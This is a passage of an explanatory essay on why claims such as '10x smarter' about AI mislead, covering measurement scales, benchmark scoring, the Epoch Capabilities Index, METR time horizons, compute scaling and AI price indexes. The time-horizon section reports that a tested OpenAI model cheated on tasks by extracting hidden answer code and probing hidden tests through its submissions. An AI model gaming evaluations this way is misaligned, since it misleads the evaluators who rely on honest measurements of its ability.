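| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Which is greater |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant | Sizes of differences |
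| Ratio | Length, or a count of objects | Multiplying by a positive constant | Ratios |

Ratios of scores are not meaningful on an interval scale, because each score x can be replaced with ax + b. The ratio of two scores then becomes (ax₂ + b)/(ax₁ + b), which differs from x₂/x₁ whenever the two scores differ and b is not zero. The ratio of two differences stays the same, because b cancels when we subtract and a cancels when we divide.

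Suppose a room warms from 10°C to 20°C and then to 40°C. The Celsius reading doubles twice, so multiplying the ratios gives a fourfold gain. In Fahrenheit, the reading goes from 50 to 68 to 104, which gives 1.36 × 1.53, or about 2.1. The multiplication is correct both times, but the answer depends on where the scale's zero is. On both scales, however, the second rise is twice as large as the first.

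Stevens listed raw test scores as ordinal. A count of correct answers has a true zero, so a student with 40 has exactly twice as many as a student with 20. But we learn much less about ability from the score, because the 20 extra questions could have been far harder than the first 20, or no harder at all.

Statisticians have long disputed this scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* objects to its use in designing statistical software, on the grounds that this ignores both old criticisms and newer ways of analysing data. *Measurement Theory* argues that the usual contrast between Celsius and Kelvin is a fallacy, because people choose every zero according to some theory. This is a fair point, and it means that a claim that one AI system is several times as capable as another would need a theory to justify its zero. Physicists have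 a theory that explains why nothing can be colder than zero kelvin, but nobody has a comparable theory of zero intelligence.

IQ scores have the same problem, because test makers put the human average at 100 only by convention. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) adapted a standard human intelligence test for AI models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored 145 on verbal comprehension and 81 on perceptual reasoning, which includes visual puzzles. Dividing the scores would make it 1.8 times as good with words as with pictures, but if the average had been set at zero, the scores would have been 45 and −19, and the ratio would have been negative.

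In an online discussion, one commenter complained that the phrase "10x average adult human intelligence" treated intelligence as a single quantity that could be ten times larger in one system than in another. We can compare two systems' error rates over a large set of tasks, or their speed or cost, but someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each counts. Another commenter replied that nobody takes "10x software engineer" to mean ten times as intelligent, only ten times as productive, or just vastly more productive.

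The reply makes the phrase more sensible by replacing intelligence with output. An employer could at least try to measure an engineer's output in dollars. But the forecaster then has to find out how much a given improvement in ability increases output, and "10x intelligence" doesn't specify that.

### Four multipliers from one benchmark

A benchmark score has a zero, so we can divide one score by another if we are clear about what we are counting. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. One question asks whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who does not fit its collaborative culture. The researchers turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, and an AI model graded the answers against it.

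They report a standard score, which gives partial credit for the share of the checklist that an answer satisfies, and a complete-answer score, which counts only the questions on which the answer satisfies every item. Both scores rose between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4, two OpenAI models released about two years apart, and we can calculate at least four multipliers from the scores.

| What we compare | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5.4 | Calculation | Multiplier |
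|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard score | 63.9% | 87.2% | 87.2 ÷ 63.9 | 1.4 |
| Complete answers | 13.2% | 47.6% | 47.6 ÷ 13.2 | 3.6 |
| Share of the checklist missed | 36.1% | 12.8% | 36.1 ÷ 12.8 | 2.8 |
| Odds on the standard score | 1.77 | 6.81 | 6.81 ÷ 1.77 | 3.8 |

All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. A student who wants ideas for an essay may care how much of the expected analysis the model covers, which rose 1.4-fold. A manager who wants to use the answer without checking it would care about the 3.6-fold rise in complete answers. An analyst who fills in the gaps has 2.8 times fewer to fill, though the remaining ones may be the hard ones. The odds, which are the share of the checklist satisfied divided by the share missed, are useful to statisticians because they have no upper limit, but few customers would think in odds.

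The share of complete answers rose faster than the standard score because one missing item makes the whole answer incomplete. For example, a model that gets each item on a ten-item checklist right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would produce a complete answer 35% of the time. If its success rate on each item rose to 99%, a 10% relative gain, the share of complete answers would rise to 90%, a 2.6-fold gain.

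Because scores stop at 100%, GPT-5.4's standard score can rise by a factor of at most 1.15 and its complete-answer score by at most 2.1. The share of the checklist it misses, however, could in principle fall tenfold several times. A forecaster could therefore use the same results to predict either that large multipliers will end or that many more will follow.

Small starting scores also make multipliers less certain. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 Turbo's complete-answer score runs from 10.7% to 15.8%, and GPT-5.4's runs from 43.9% to 51.4%. The multiplier could therefore be as low as 2.8 (43.9/15.8) or as high as 4.8 (51.4/10.7). When two models are close, the choice of score can determine which one ranks higher. Claude Fable 5, a much larger model than its predecessors, scored slightly below Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the standard score (88.0% against 88.4%) and slightly above it on complete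 answers (50.9% against 49.6%). Both gaps are well within the margin of error.

Comparing odds can produce much larger numbers. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also wrote a harder test for AI models and used it to compare six of Google's Gemini models. Compared with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the odds of a correct answer were about 10 times higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 32 times higher for 3.0 Flash and over 50 times higher for 3.1 Pro.

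The effect of a fiftyfold rise in the odds on the number of correct answers depends on the starting point. If the old model got 10% of a set of questions right, the new one would get about 85% right, or 8.5 times as many rather than 50. If the old model got 50% right, the new one would get 98%, about twice as many. If it already got 90% right, the new one would get only about a tenth more questions right. Progress also differed greatly between skills, which the average doesn't show. The models came close to mastering algebra problems in words, but improved much more slowly on the same kind of problem in pictures, and made little progress at spotting what was missing from an image.

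### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark eventually becomes too easy, which is one reason to use a combined score such as the ECI. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index rests on a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI knows only the scores, so it uses a statistical program to search for the values of C, D and α that fit them best. No model has to take every benchmark. If models 1 and 2 share one benchmark, and models 2 and 3 share another, the program can compare model 1 with model 3.

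A model's odds on a benchmark are its score divided by its shortfall from 100%. Under the formula, the odds equal e^(α(C − D)), so when the model's capability rises from C₁ to C₂, its odds grow by a factor of e^(α(C₂ − C₁)), which doesn't depend on the difficulty D. Equal differences in ECI are therefore equal amounts of progress in the sense that a ten-point gain multiplies the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor whether the model started at 100 or at 140.

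However, the factor varies between benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty but different slopes. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a factor of 1.5, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a factor of almost three.

The ratio of two ECI scores has no meaning because the zero is arbitrary. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, that we can add the same number to every capability and every difficulty without changing any predicted score. We can also multiply them all by a constant if we divide the slopes by it. The researchers set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

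The effect on ratios is easy to see.

| Choice of scale | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | GPT-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ECI | 130 | 150 | 1.15 |
| Zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande | 1.81 | 2.65 | 1.46 |
| Zero at GPT-4's capability | 0.21 | 1.05 | 5.0 |

The last row subtracts GPT-4's capability, 1.60, from both numbers in the row above. The models haven't changed, but the subtraction raises the ratio of GPT-5's capability to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 1.15 to 5.

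We can still compare differences between scores. OpenAI's o1-mini was about half as far above GPT-4 as GPT-5 was, whichever zero we choose. We can also divide one rate of progress by another, as in Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview in the previous section. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 a year afterwards. Progress therefore became 1.95 times as fast, but this does not mean that the models became 1.95 times as capable.

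Even the differences depend on assumptions. The researchers chose an S-shaped curve to link capability to scores, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale. They also assumed that one number can describe a model, which they acknowledge is false. Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which would raise a model's ECI by more than its general ability.

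Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that other things we care about may not rise linearly with the index. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would mean a 16-fold increase in task length. Dividing the two models' scores gives 1.15x, but that number isn't a ratio of any meaningful quantity.

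### Time horizons

The task-length measure comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled human needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. It then has each AI model attempt every task several times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. The 50% horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

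Hours have a true zero, so one time horizon can be twice as long as another. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) compares GPT-2, which could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, with GPT-5, which could do tasks that take about three hours. Three hours is 5,400 times as long as two seconds, so Lee writes that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times "harder".

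This is a real ratio of task lengths, but it is less exact than it looks. One of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), says the long-run trend would hardly change whether GPT-2's horizon were half a second or three seconds. The multiplier, however, would fall from 21,600 to 3,600. An error that affects all tasks equally would cancel: if every human time were 25% too long, both horizons would be 25% too long and their ratio would still be right. But for most of its longer tasks, METR estimated the human times instead of recording them. If those estimates in particular were too long, the newest models' gains would look too large.

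A task 5,400 times as long may also not be 5,400 times as hard. METR counts work as one long task only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. An example is debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. We would expect a model with a one-hour horizon to solve about half of them already, so a tenfold longer horizon could at most double the number it solves. The longer horizon would add the ability to do some jobs that the old model usually failed.

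METR's developer says that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI with a longer horizon may need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. Suppose an engineer has to step in 16 times on a project, for ten minutes each time. With a new model that has twice the horizon, she steps in eight times, for 15 minutes each. Her time falls from 160 minutes to 120, a gain of about 1.3x.

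The success rate matters too. A company cannot hand over its payroll to a system that gets it right half the time, and some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more. Nor can we carry a horizon from one kind of work to another. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but for tasks that require a model to look at a computer screen and operate it, they are 40 to 100 times shorter. (Researchers also dispute how well METR's tidy tasks match ordinary work in software.)

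The measurements have become very uncertain as models have started to solve the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. This was twice the estimate for the previous leader. But Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR now considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

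GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, posed a further difficulty because it often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the model's horizon under three rules for treating these attempts. The last column compares each result with Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

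| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Multiplier over Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0.9 |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 5.9 |
| As success | Over 270 hours | | Over 22 |

So the model could be slightly worse than Opus 4.6, six times better or more than 22 times better, depending on the scoring rule. If a model cheats on a task it could have solved honestly, counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability, while counting it as a success gives it credit for work it did not do. Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

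METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. The 270-hour figure depends on a decision about how to treat cheating, so any chain of multiplied gains that included it would depend on that decision too.

### What ten times the input buys

Forecasters often avoid these problems by measuring inputs such as computation, which is clearly on a ratio scale. They then have to say what ten times as much computation achieves. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that it achieves surprisingly little on the usual technical measures.

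Ord starts with a 2020 paper in which OpenAI researchers measured how a language model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts text, falls as they use more computation. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much. If we define accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, the computation required rises with the 20th power of accuracy:

computation = k × accuracy^20.

Ten times the computation therefore multiplies accuracy by the 20th root of ten, or about 1.12. Three tenfold increases multiply it by 1.12 × 1.12 × 1.12, or about 1.4, and six multiply it by about 2. The chain argument holds for both computation and accuracy, but a thousandfold gain in computation produces only about a 40% gain in accuracy. Ord adds that better algorithms have so far reduced k, the constant at the front, without reducing the exponent.

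The numbers depend on measuring loss from zero, just as ratios of temperatures depend on where the scale puts zero. No model could reach a loss of zero, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a loss of 2 is unavoidable. Then the fall from 6 to 3 cuts the avoidable loss from 4 to 1, which is a fourfold improvement rather than a twofold one.

Loss is also a poor guide to what people can do with a model. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 70 times as much computation as the model before, and users saw a clear leap each time. Ord accepts this, and thinks real-world value may grow much faster than the technical measures, perhaps fast enough to justify the cost. His paradox is a good reason not to read a tenfold increase in computation as a tenfold improvement, but it can't be used to predict how useful the next model will be.

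In October 2025, Ord made a similar argument about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards its successes. He took his figures from charts of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Letting such a model think for 100 times as long raised its score on a hard mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. On this trend, raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much of it.

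Ord puts the jump from one numbered GPT model to the next at about 100 times the computation in the older kind of training. He estimated that matching this jump would take roughly 1,000 times as much thinking, or a million times as much reinforcement learning. These figures are rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the original charts, and Ord calls the comparison with older training an educated guess.

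His account also shows that a tenfold increase in one input can be misleading when that input is a small part of the total. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for its o3 model as for o1. If, as Ord supposes, this raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of the older kind alone, the total rose by only 9%. Once a company spends equally on both kinds, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord concluded that cheap gains from this source were nearly over and that progress from computation would slow. METR's estimates rose from about three hours for GPT-5, released two months before he wrote, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released four months after. They show no slowdown over that period, though they do not show which input was responsible.

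In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt imagines AI systems good enough to do all the research at an AI company. He guesses that their work would raise effective compute about a millionfold in the first year. To work out what this would mean, he divides the benefit of each tenfold increase into three parts.

| Part of the gain | One tenfold step | Six tenfold steps |
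|---|---|---|
| Copies of the AI running at once | 3x | About 730x |
| Speed of each copy | 1.25x | About 3.8x |
| Skill of each copy | 1.2 standard deviations | 7.2 standard deviations |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's abilities are spread around the average. The first two rows are ratios, so Greenblatt can multiply them together and across steps. With some rounding, he gets from the equivalent of a million human researchers to four billion. Skill has no true zero, so he adds the gains in skill instead. A millionfold increase in effective compute becomes a several-thousandfold increase in the quantity of work, plus an improvement in its quality that nobody can express as a multiple.

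He also tried to express skill as a ratio, by rank. A programmer who goes from 1,000th best in the world to 100th has improved tenfold in rank, and he first supposed that each tenfold increase in effective compute brought a 20-fold improvement in rank. But a gain of one standard deviation changes rank by a larger factor at higher levels of skill. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the middle ranks about 300,000th, and someone two above ranks about 50,000th, a sixfold improvement. Going from three to four takes a person from about 2,700th to 63rd, a more than fortyfold improvement. Greenblatt prefers standard deviations, partly because rank seems to understate progress beyond the human range. He thinks, for example, that the best AI we could build for the board game Go would beat the best player from a billion Earths.

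His figure of 1.2 comes mainly from exams. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a college entrance exam, by 1.2 on the law school exam and by 1.9 on a calculus exam. He estimates that GPT-4 used 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, so a tenfold increase corresponds to around one standard deviation. OpenAI's successive reasoning models gave similar results in programming and mathematics contests. He also considered the link between brain size and IQ in people, which is slightly positive. Extrapolating it to a brain ten times as large gives a gain of as much as six standard deviations, though he notes that this could be too high because ageing and genes may affect both brain size and IQ. This raises his estimate somewhat, but he gives more weight to the results from AI models because he expects automated research to continue roughly the same trend, at least at first.

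Greenblatt calls the post speculative and says his estimate has "huge error bars". The evidence mixes the spread of ability in the general population with the spread among professionals, and the two probably differ. He has since clarified that the estimate is about better algorithms rather than more hardware, and that a tenfold step is probably worth substantially less at present levels of ability. Seven standard deviations would take AI far beyond any human we could compare it with. He thinks that in some fields a system six standard deviations better than the best human might not do the job much better.

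## How can usefulness be compared when the tasks differ?

In the first section's example, one product made a lawyer's drafting 10x faster and the next made searching case law 10x faster, but the total gain was 10x rather than 100x. That calculation was easy because the lawyer's tasks stayed the same. In practice, people change what they do when some tasks become faster, which makes the gain harder to calculate. Economists have the same difficulty, which they call the index-number problem, when they measure the cost of living, because households buy different goods from one year to the next.

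### Old tasks or new ones?

Suppose a company uses AI to draft letters and write computer scripts, which cost $10 each, and starts with 90 letters and 10 scripts a month. A new release cuts the cost of a script to $1 but leaves letters at $10. At that price, the company orders 500 scripts a month and cuts its letters to 50.

| | Old basket (90 letters, 10 scripts) | New basket (50 letters, 500 scripts) |
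|---|---|---|
| Cost at old prices | $1,000 | $5,500 |
| Cost at new prices | $910 | $1,000 |
| Multiplier | 1.1 | 5.5 |

Weighting by the old basket gives a Laspeyres index, and weighting by the new one gives a Paasche index, after two German economists of the nineteenth century. (Economists usually divide the new cost by the old. The table does the reverse, so that a larger number means a larger gain.)

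The Laspeyres figure tends to be too low. The company could have kept its old tasks and saved $90, but it preferred the new mix, so it presumably gained more than that. The Paasche figure tends to be too high, because a company with $1,000 to spend would never have paid $5,500 for the new mix. The economist Irving Fisher favoured a compromise, the square root of their product, which is about 2.5 here.

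If the company's preferences haven't changed, and it would divide a larger budget in the same proportions, the true gain is between 1.1x and 5.5x. Fisher's figure is a sensible choice within that range, but it doesn't narrow the range. When the two baskets yield such different figures, a forecaster should report both.

People often base claims about AI on the new basket without saying so. The company can truthfully report that its 500 scripts would once have cost $5,000, but it would not have ordered them at that price.

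### Averages that multiply wrongly

Averaging the multipliers for each task is not a sound way to avoid choosing weights, because multiplying those averages across successive models can give a large gain when performance hasn't changed. Suppose a new model is 10x better than the last at task A and 10x worse at task B. Its average multiplier is (10 + 0.1)/2, or 5.05. The next model reverses both changes, which returns performance on both tasks to where it started. Its average multiplier is also 5.05, so multiplying the two averages gives a gain of 25.5x.

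The average is misleading because it gives a tenfold gain far more weight than the tenfold loss that would cancel it. The gain raises a ratio from 1 to 10, while the loss lowers it only from 1 to 0.1.

Philip Fleming and John Wallace warned computer engineers about this in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986). If one computer is ten times faster on one program and its rival is ten times faster on another, whichever we use as the baseline, the other looks about five times slower on average. They recommended the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios. In the example with two tasks, each step then gives √(10 × 0.1) = 1, so the two steps multiply to 1.

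To see why this works, write a and b for performance on the two tasks, with 0 for before and 1 for after:

√((a₁/a₀) × (b₁/b₀)) = √(a₁b₁) / √(a₀b₀).

The geometric mean of the two multipliers equals √(ab) after the change divided by √(ab) before it, where a and b are the quantities that the multipliers scale. When the gains from successive changes are multiplied, the intermediate values of √(ab) therefore cancel, which the chain argument requires.

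The geometric mean of two speedups a and b, √(ab), weights them equally, even if one task takes much more time than the other. Suppose an office spends 99 hours a month on reports and one hour on invoices. A tool that makes only invoices 100x faster has a geometric mean gain of 10x, but it cuts the office's total work only from 100 hours to about 99. A tool that makes only reports 100x faster has the same geometric mean gain, but it cuts the total to about two hours.

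We can give more weight to the larger task by raising each multiplier to the power of that task's share of the hours. This gives gains of 1.05x for the invoice tool and 95x for the report tool, while the true speedups are 1.01x and 50x. That is a great improvement but still not exact. The shares also change as soon as the office adopts a tool. Once reports are 100x faster, they take up only half of the remaining hours, so the old weights no longer apply.

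### Drift in chained indexes

Statisticians often keep their weights current by chaining, which means calculating the change over each month or year with a recent basket and multiplying the results. The product can be wrong even if they measure every step correctly.

For example, a company sends 50 jobs a month to each of two AI services, which both charge $10 a job. In February the first service halves its price, and the company sends it 150 jobs and the other 25. In March the price returns to $10, and the company again sends 50 jobs to each.

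With January's basket, the cost falls from $1,000 to $750 in February, a ratio of 0.75. With February's basket, it rises from $1,000 to $1,750 in March, a ratio of 1.75. The product of the two ratios is 1.31, so the chained index shows a 31% rise since January, although both prices are back at their January levels. Three such offers would more than double the index.

Economists call this chain drift. Fisher's index avoids it in this example, because purchases return to their old level along with prices. But Fisher's index could have drifted too if the company had ordered March's work early, in February, and then ordered almost nothing in March.

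Comparing the first and last products directly on the same tasks will reveal drift. Nordhaus did this when he compared a personal computer with a person doing sums by hand. The comparison requires tasks that both products can do, which is a problem when the oldest model can't do the newest model's most valuable work.

### Tasks that no earlier model could do

METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure AI ability, points out that the cost of reaching a given score is finite only if the model can reach it. The fall in cost would be an adequate measure of progress if each new generation only did the same work for a tenth of the money, but METR sees some reason to think that new models also reach scores that were almost impossible for earlier ones at any expense. Epoch AI similarly notes that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks they could not do before, however long they worked. Such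 a task has no finite multiplier, because the earlier model's cost is infinite.

Price statisticians have the same problem with new products, since mobile phones, for example, had no price in 1900. The British economist John Hicks suggested treating a new product as if it had always been on sale at the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. Its arrival then counts as a fall from that price to the actual one.

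The zero-demand price is hard to find because it lies far from any price that sellers have charged. Suppose a new AI service checks tax returns for $20 each and has 1,000 customers. Here are two guesses about how demand depends on the price.

| Price | Customers if demand follows a straight line | Customers if demand halves when the price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| $18 | 1,100 | 1,111 |
| $20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
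| $22 | 900 | 909 |
| $40 | 0 | 500 |
| $2,000 | 0 | 10 |

A seller who tried prices between $18 and $22 could hardly tell the two patterns apart. But with the straight line, demand falls to zero at $40, which makes the invention a 2x gain, while with the other pattern demand never reaches zero, which makes the gain infinite. The multiplier therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the demand curve.

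It is often easier to compare the new model with a person. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), by Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues, defines the expected cost of a correct answer as

cost of one attempt / probability that it succeeds.

If a model costs 50 cents per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time, each correct answer costs $2. The method also includes the cost of a human expert. If the expert charges $50 and no earlier model could do the task, the cost has fallen from $50 to $2, a gain of 25x.

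This method gives a sensible number for many new tasks, but only if someone can recognise the correct answer. If checking each attempt takes $5 of a person's time, the four attempts needed on average cost $22 in total, and the gain shrinks to 2.3x. The method also fails for tasks that no expert can do.

The expert's fee may also be far more than the task is worth. Some people who would never pay $50 for the answer might pay $5. If the new model's answer costs $2, they gain $3, and calling that a 25x gain would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

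Economists therefore also estimate willingness to pay, the most that someone would give for the service. They can ask people or watch how they respond to different prices. This measure works for any task, including one that no person could do, but it depends on how much money people have as well as how useful they find the service. A bank might pay more for a trivial convenience than a poor patient could pay for a diagnosis. The answer also depends on whether people already have the service. In the mug experiment in the first section, owners wanted more than twice as much to give up a mug as other people would pay for one. Similarly, someone who has never used an AI tool might pay $30 a month for it, while someone who relies on it could want $70 a month to give it up.

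### What improves between generations

AI progress includes both doing new tasks and doing old tasks more efficiently. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models. They compared three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also included older results for ten models on a set of cybersecurity puzzles.

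They let each model attempt every task several times, with 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as such tests usually allow. They then measured three quantities:

- reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts;
- efficiency, the number of tokens it writes to solve a task within its reach;
- reliability, the share of attempts at such tasks that succeed.

The table shows where newer models did better by a statistically significant margin.

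| Test | Greater reach | Fewer tokens per solution | Greater reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity puzzles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Yes, slightly | Yes | Yes |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Yes | No clear change | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | Yes | No clear change | Yes |
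| HealthBench (medical advice) | Yes | Yes | No clear change |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. They found the same overall pattern when they looked only at tasks that every model could solve. They made this check because newer models solve harder tasks, which naturally take more tokens and could make those models look less efficient than they are. The mathematics result is weaker than the others because it rests on only 12 problems, some of which newer models may have seen in training.

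Gains in efficiency and reliability can be multiplied together. If a new model needs half as many tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time instead of 40%, its expected cost per success is a quarter of the old model's at the same price per token. Reliability can't double again from 80%, though efficiency can. Gains in reach can't be included in this calculation, because the old model never succeeds at the newly reachable tasks and so has no cost per success to compare. Reach was the only one of the three to improve on all six tests, so a forecast that multiplies only cost reductions leaves out the most consistent kind of progress.

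The rules of the test also affect the size of the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, researchers let models submit multiple answers to a question and gave credit if any was correct. This raised the success rate 1.4-fold without feedback and twofold when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right. A user with no answer key might not know which answer to believe, so the same gain could be worth much less in practice.

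### Cheaper tokens and cheaper tasks

AI companies usually charge software developers by the token, so a task can cost more even when the price per token falls. If the price per token falls tenfold but a new model uses 20 times as many tokens on a task, the task costs twice as much. Models that reason at length before answering have made the difference between token price and task cost important.

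Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price they could find for them. They used data from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how fast the cost of reaching a fixed score had fallen. Their main estimates cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The last column compounds these estimates over three years.

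| Benchmark | Fall in cost per year | 90% confidence interval | Compounded over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 150x (15x to 1,500x) |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 1,600x (145x to 17,000x) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x | 100x (0.3x to 33,000x) |

The interval for software includes figures below 1, so the data are consistent with no fall in cost. Even for science, which has the most data, the total fall after three years is uncertain by a factor of about 100. Costs also fell more slowly when the researchers included every model in their data, by 3.8x a year for science, 7.0x for mathematics and 1.6x for software.

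Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rose by 3x to 18x a year, because each further improvement took a larger model or longer reasoning. Customers can't combine "10x cheaper" and "10x better" to get 100 times as much for their money, because the lower price is for last year's performance and this year's best performance costs more. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores improved only about half as fast when they held the cost constant.

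In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 13 a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that this estimate also accounts for the number of tokens each model uses, and covers five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games since 2023. On GPQA Diamond, an OpenAI model from January 2025 cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched its performance for 0.04 cents a question, roughly a 725-fold fall.

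The decline in cost slows over time, however. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost falls by about 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new and by 32% a quarter two years later, equivalent to 75x and 4.7x a year. Extrapolating from a recent breakthrough would therefore greatly exaggerate the later savings. Developers may also have trained their models for these particular tests. And few customers switch to the cheapest model every time a new one appears, so they save less, as Pplware notes.

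Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead measured how the general level of token prices had changed for models of the same quality, and found a much slower fall. One simple method, a matched-model index, tracks each model's price from month to month. This index fell by only 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, and the index does not capture the improvement, just as official indexes did not capture the switch from gas to electric light.

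Zhu's preferred method is a hedonic index, which estimates how much buyers normally pay for extra quality. It fits an equation of the form

logarithm of price = constant + b × capability + effect of the month

to thousands of listed prices, with each model's capability estimated from many benchmarks. The monthly effects show how prices would have changed if capability had stayed the same. They fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 59%, so tokens of a given quality became about 1.7x cheaper each year. The average listed price actually rose slightly over the period, and the whole fall came from better models.

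This result depends on the distances between models on the capability scale. Ten benchmarks connect the older models to the newer ones, and Zhu found signs that newer models might have trained on the questions in six of them. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but in one version of the calculation it reduced the estimated fall in price from 2.4x to 1.5x a year. Across all the main versions, the estimate ranged from 1.4x to 2.4x a year, which would compound to between 5.5x and 86x over five years.

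The choice of weights matters here too, because the index counts every listing equally, however few people use it. For 56 models with usage data for 2025, a similar index fell 7x in a year without weights and 22x when Zhu weighted each model by the tokens customers bought. The confidence intervals of the two figures overlap, so the true effect of weighting could be much smaller.

The slow fall in Zhu's index doesn't refute the faster estimates, because the studies measured different things. Epoch AI and Gundlach's team tracked the cost of using the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whereas Zhu tracked list prices across the market. The studies also cover different periods. The choice of measure matters a lot when gains are multiplied. Over three years, 1.7x a year gives about 5x, and 13x a year gives about 2,200x.

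Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but the data were too weak to show whether it rose or fell. Two of the three methods suggested a rise and one suggested a fall, and every confidence interval included no change. The main problem was that Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model used per task, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn a result on task prices that appeared in the first version of the paper.

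Prices in 2025 and 2026 also didn't fall at a steady rate that could be extrapolated. Half the fall in Zhu's main index happened in two months, because important new models entered the data then. The index did not fall at all from January to July 2026.

### Spending and profit

Spending might seem to solve the problem of how to weight tasks, because customers decide how much each task matters when they spend money. Spending is measured on a ratio scale, it covers new tasks as soon as anyone pays for them, and developers can't raise it by training for a test.

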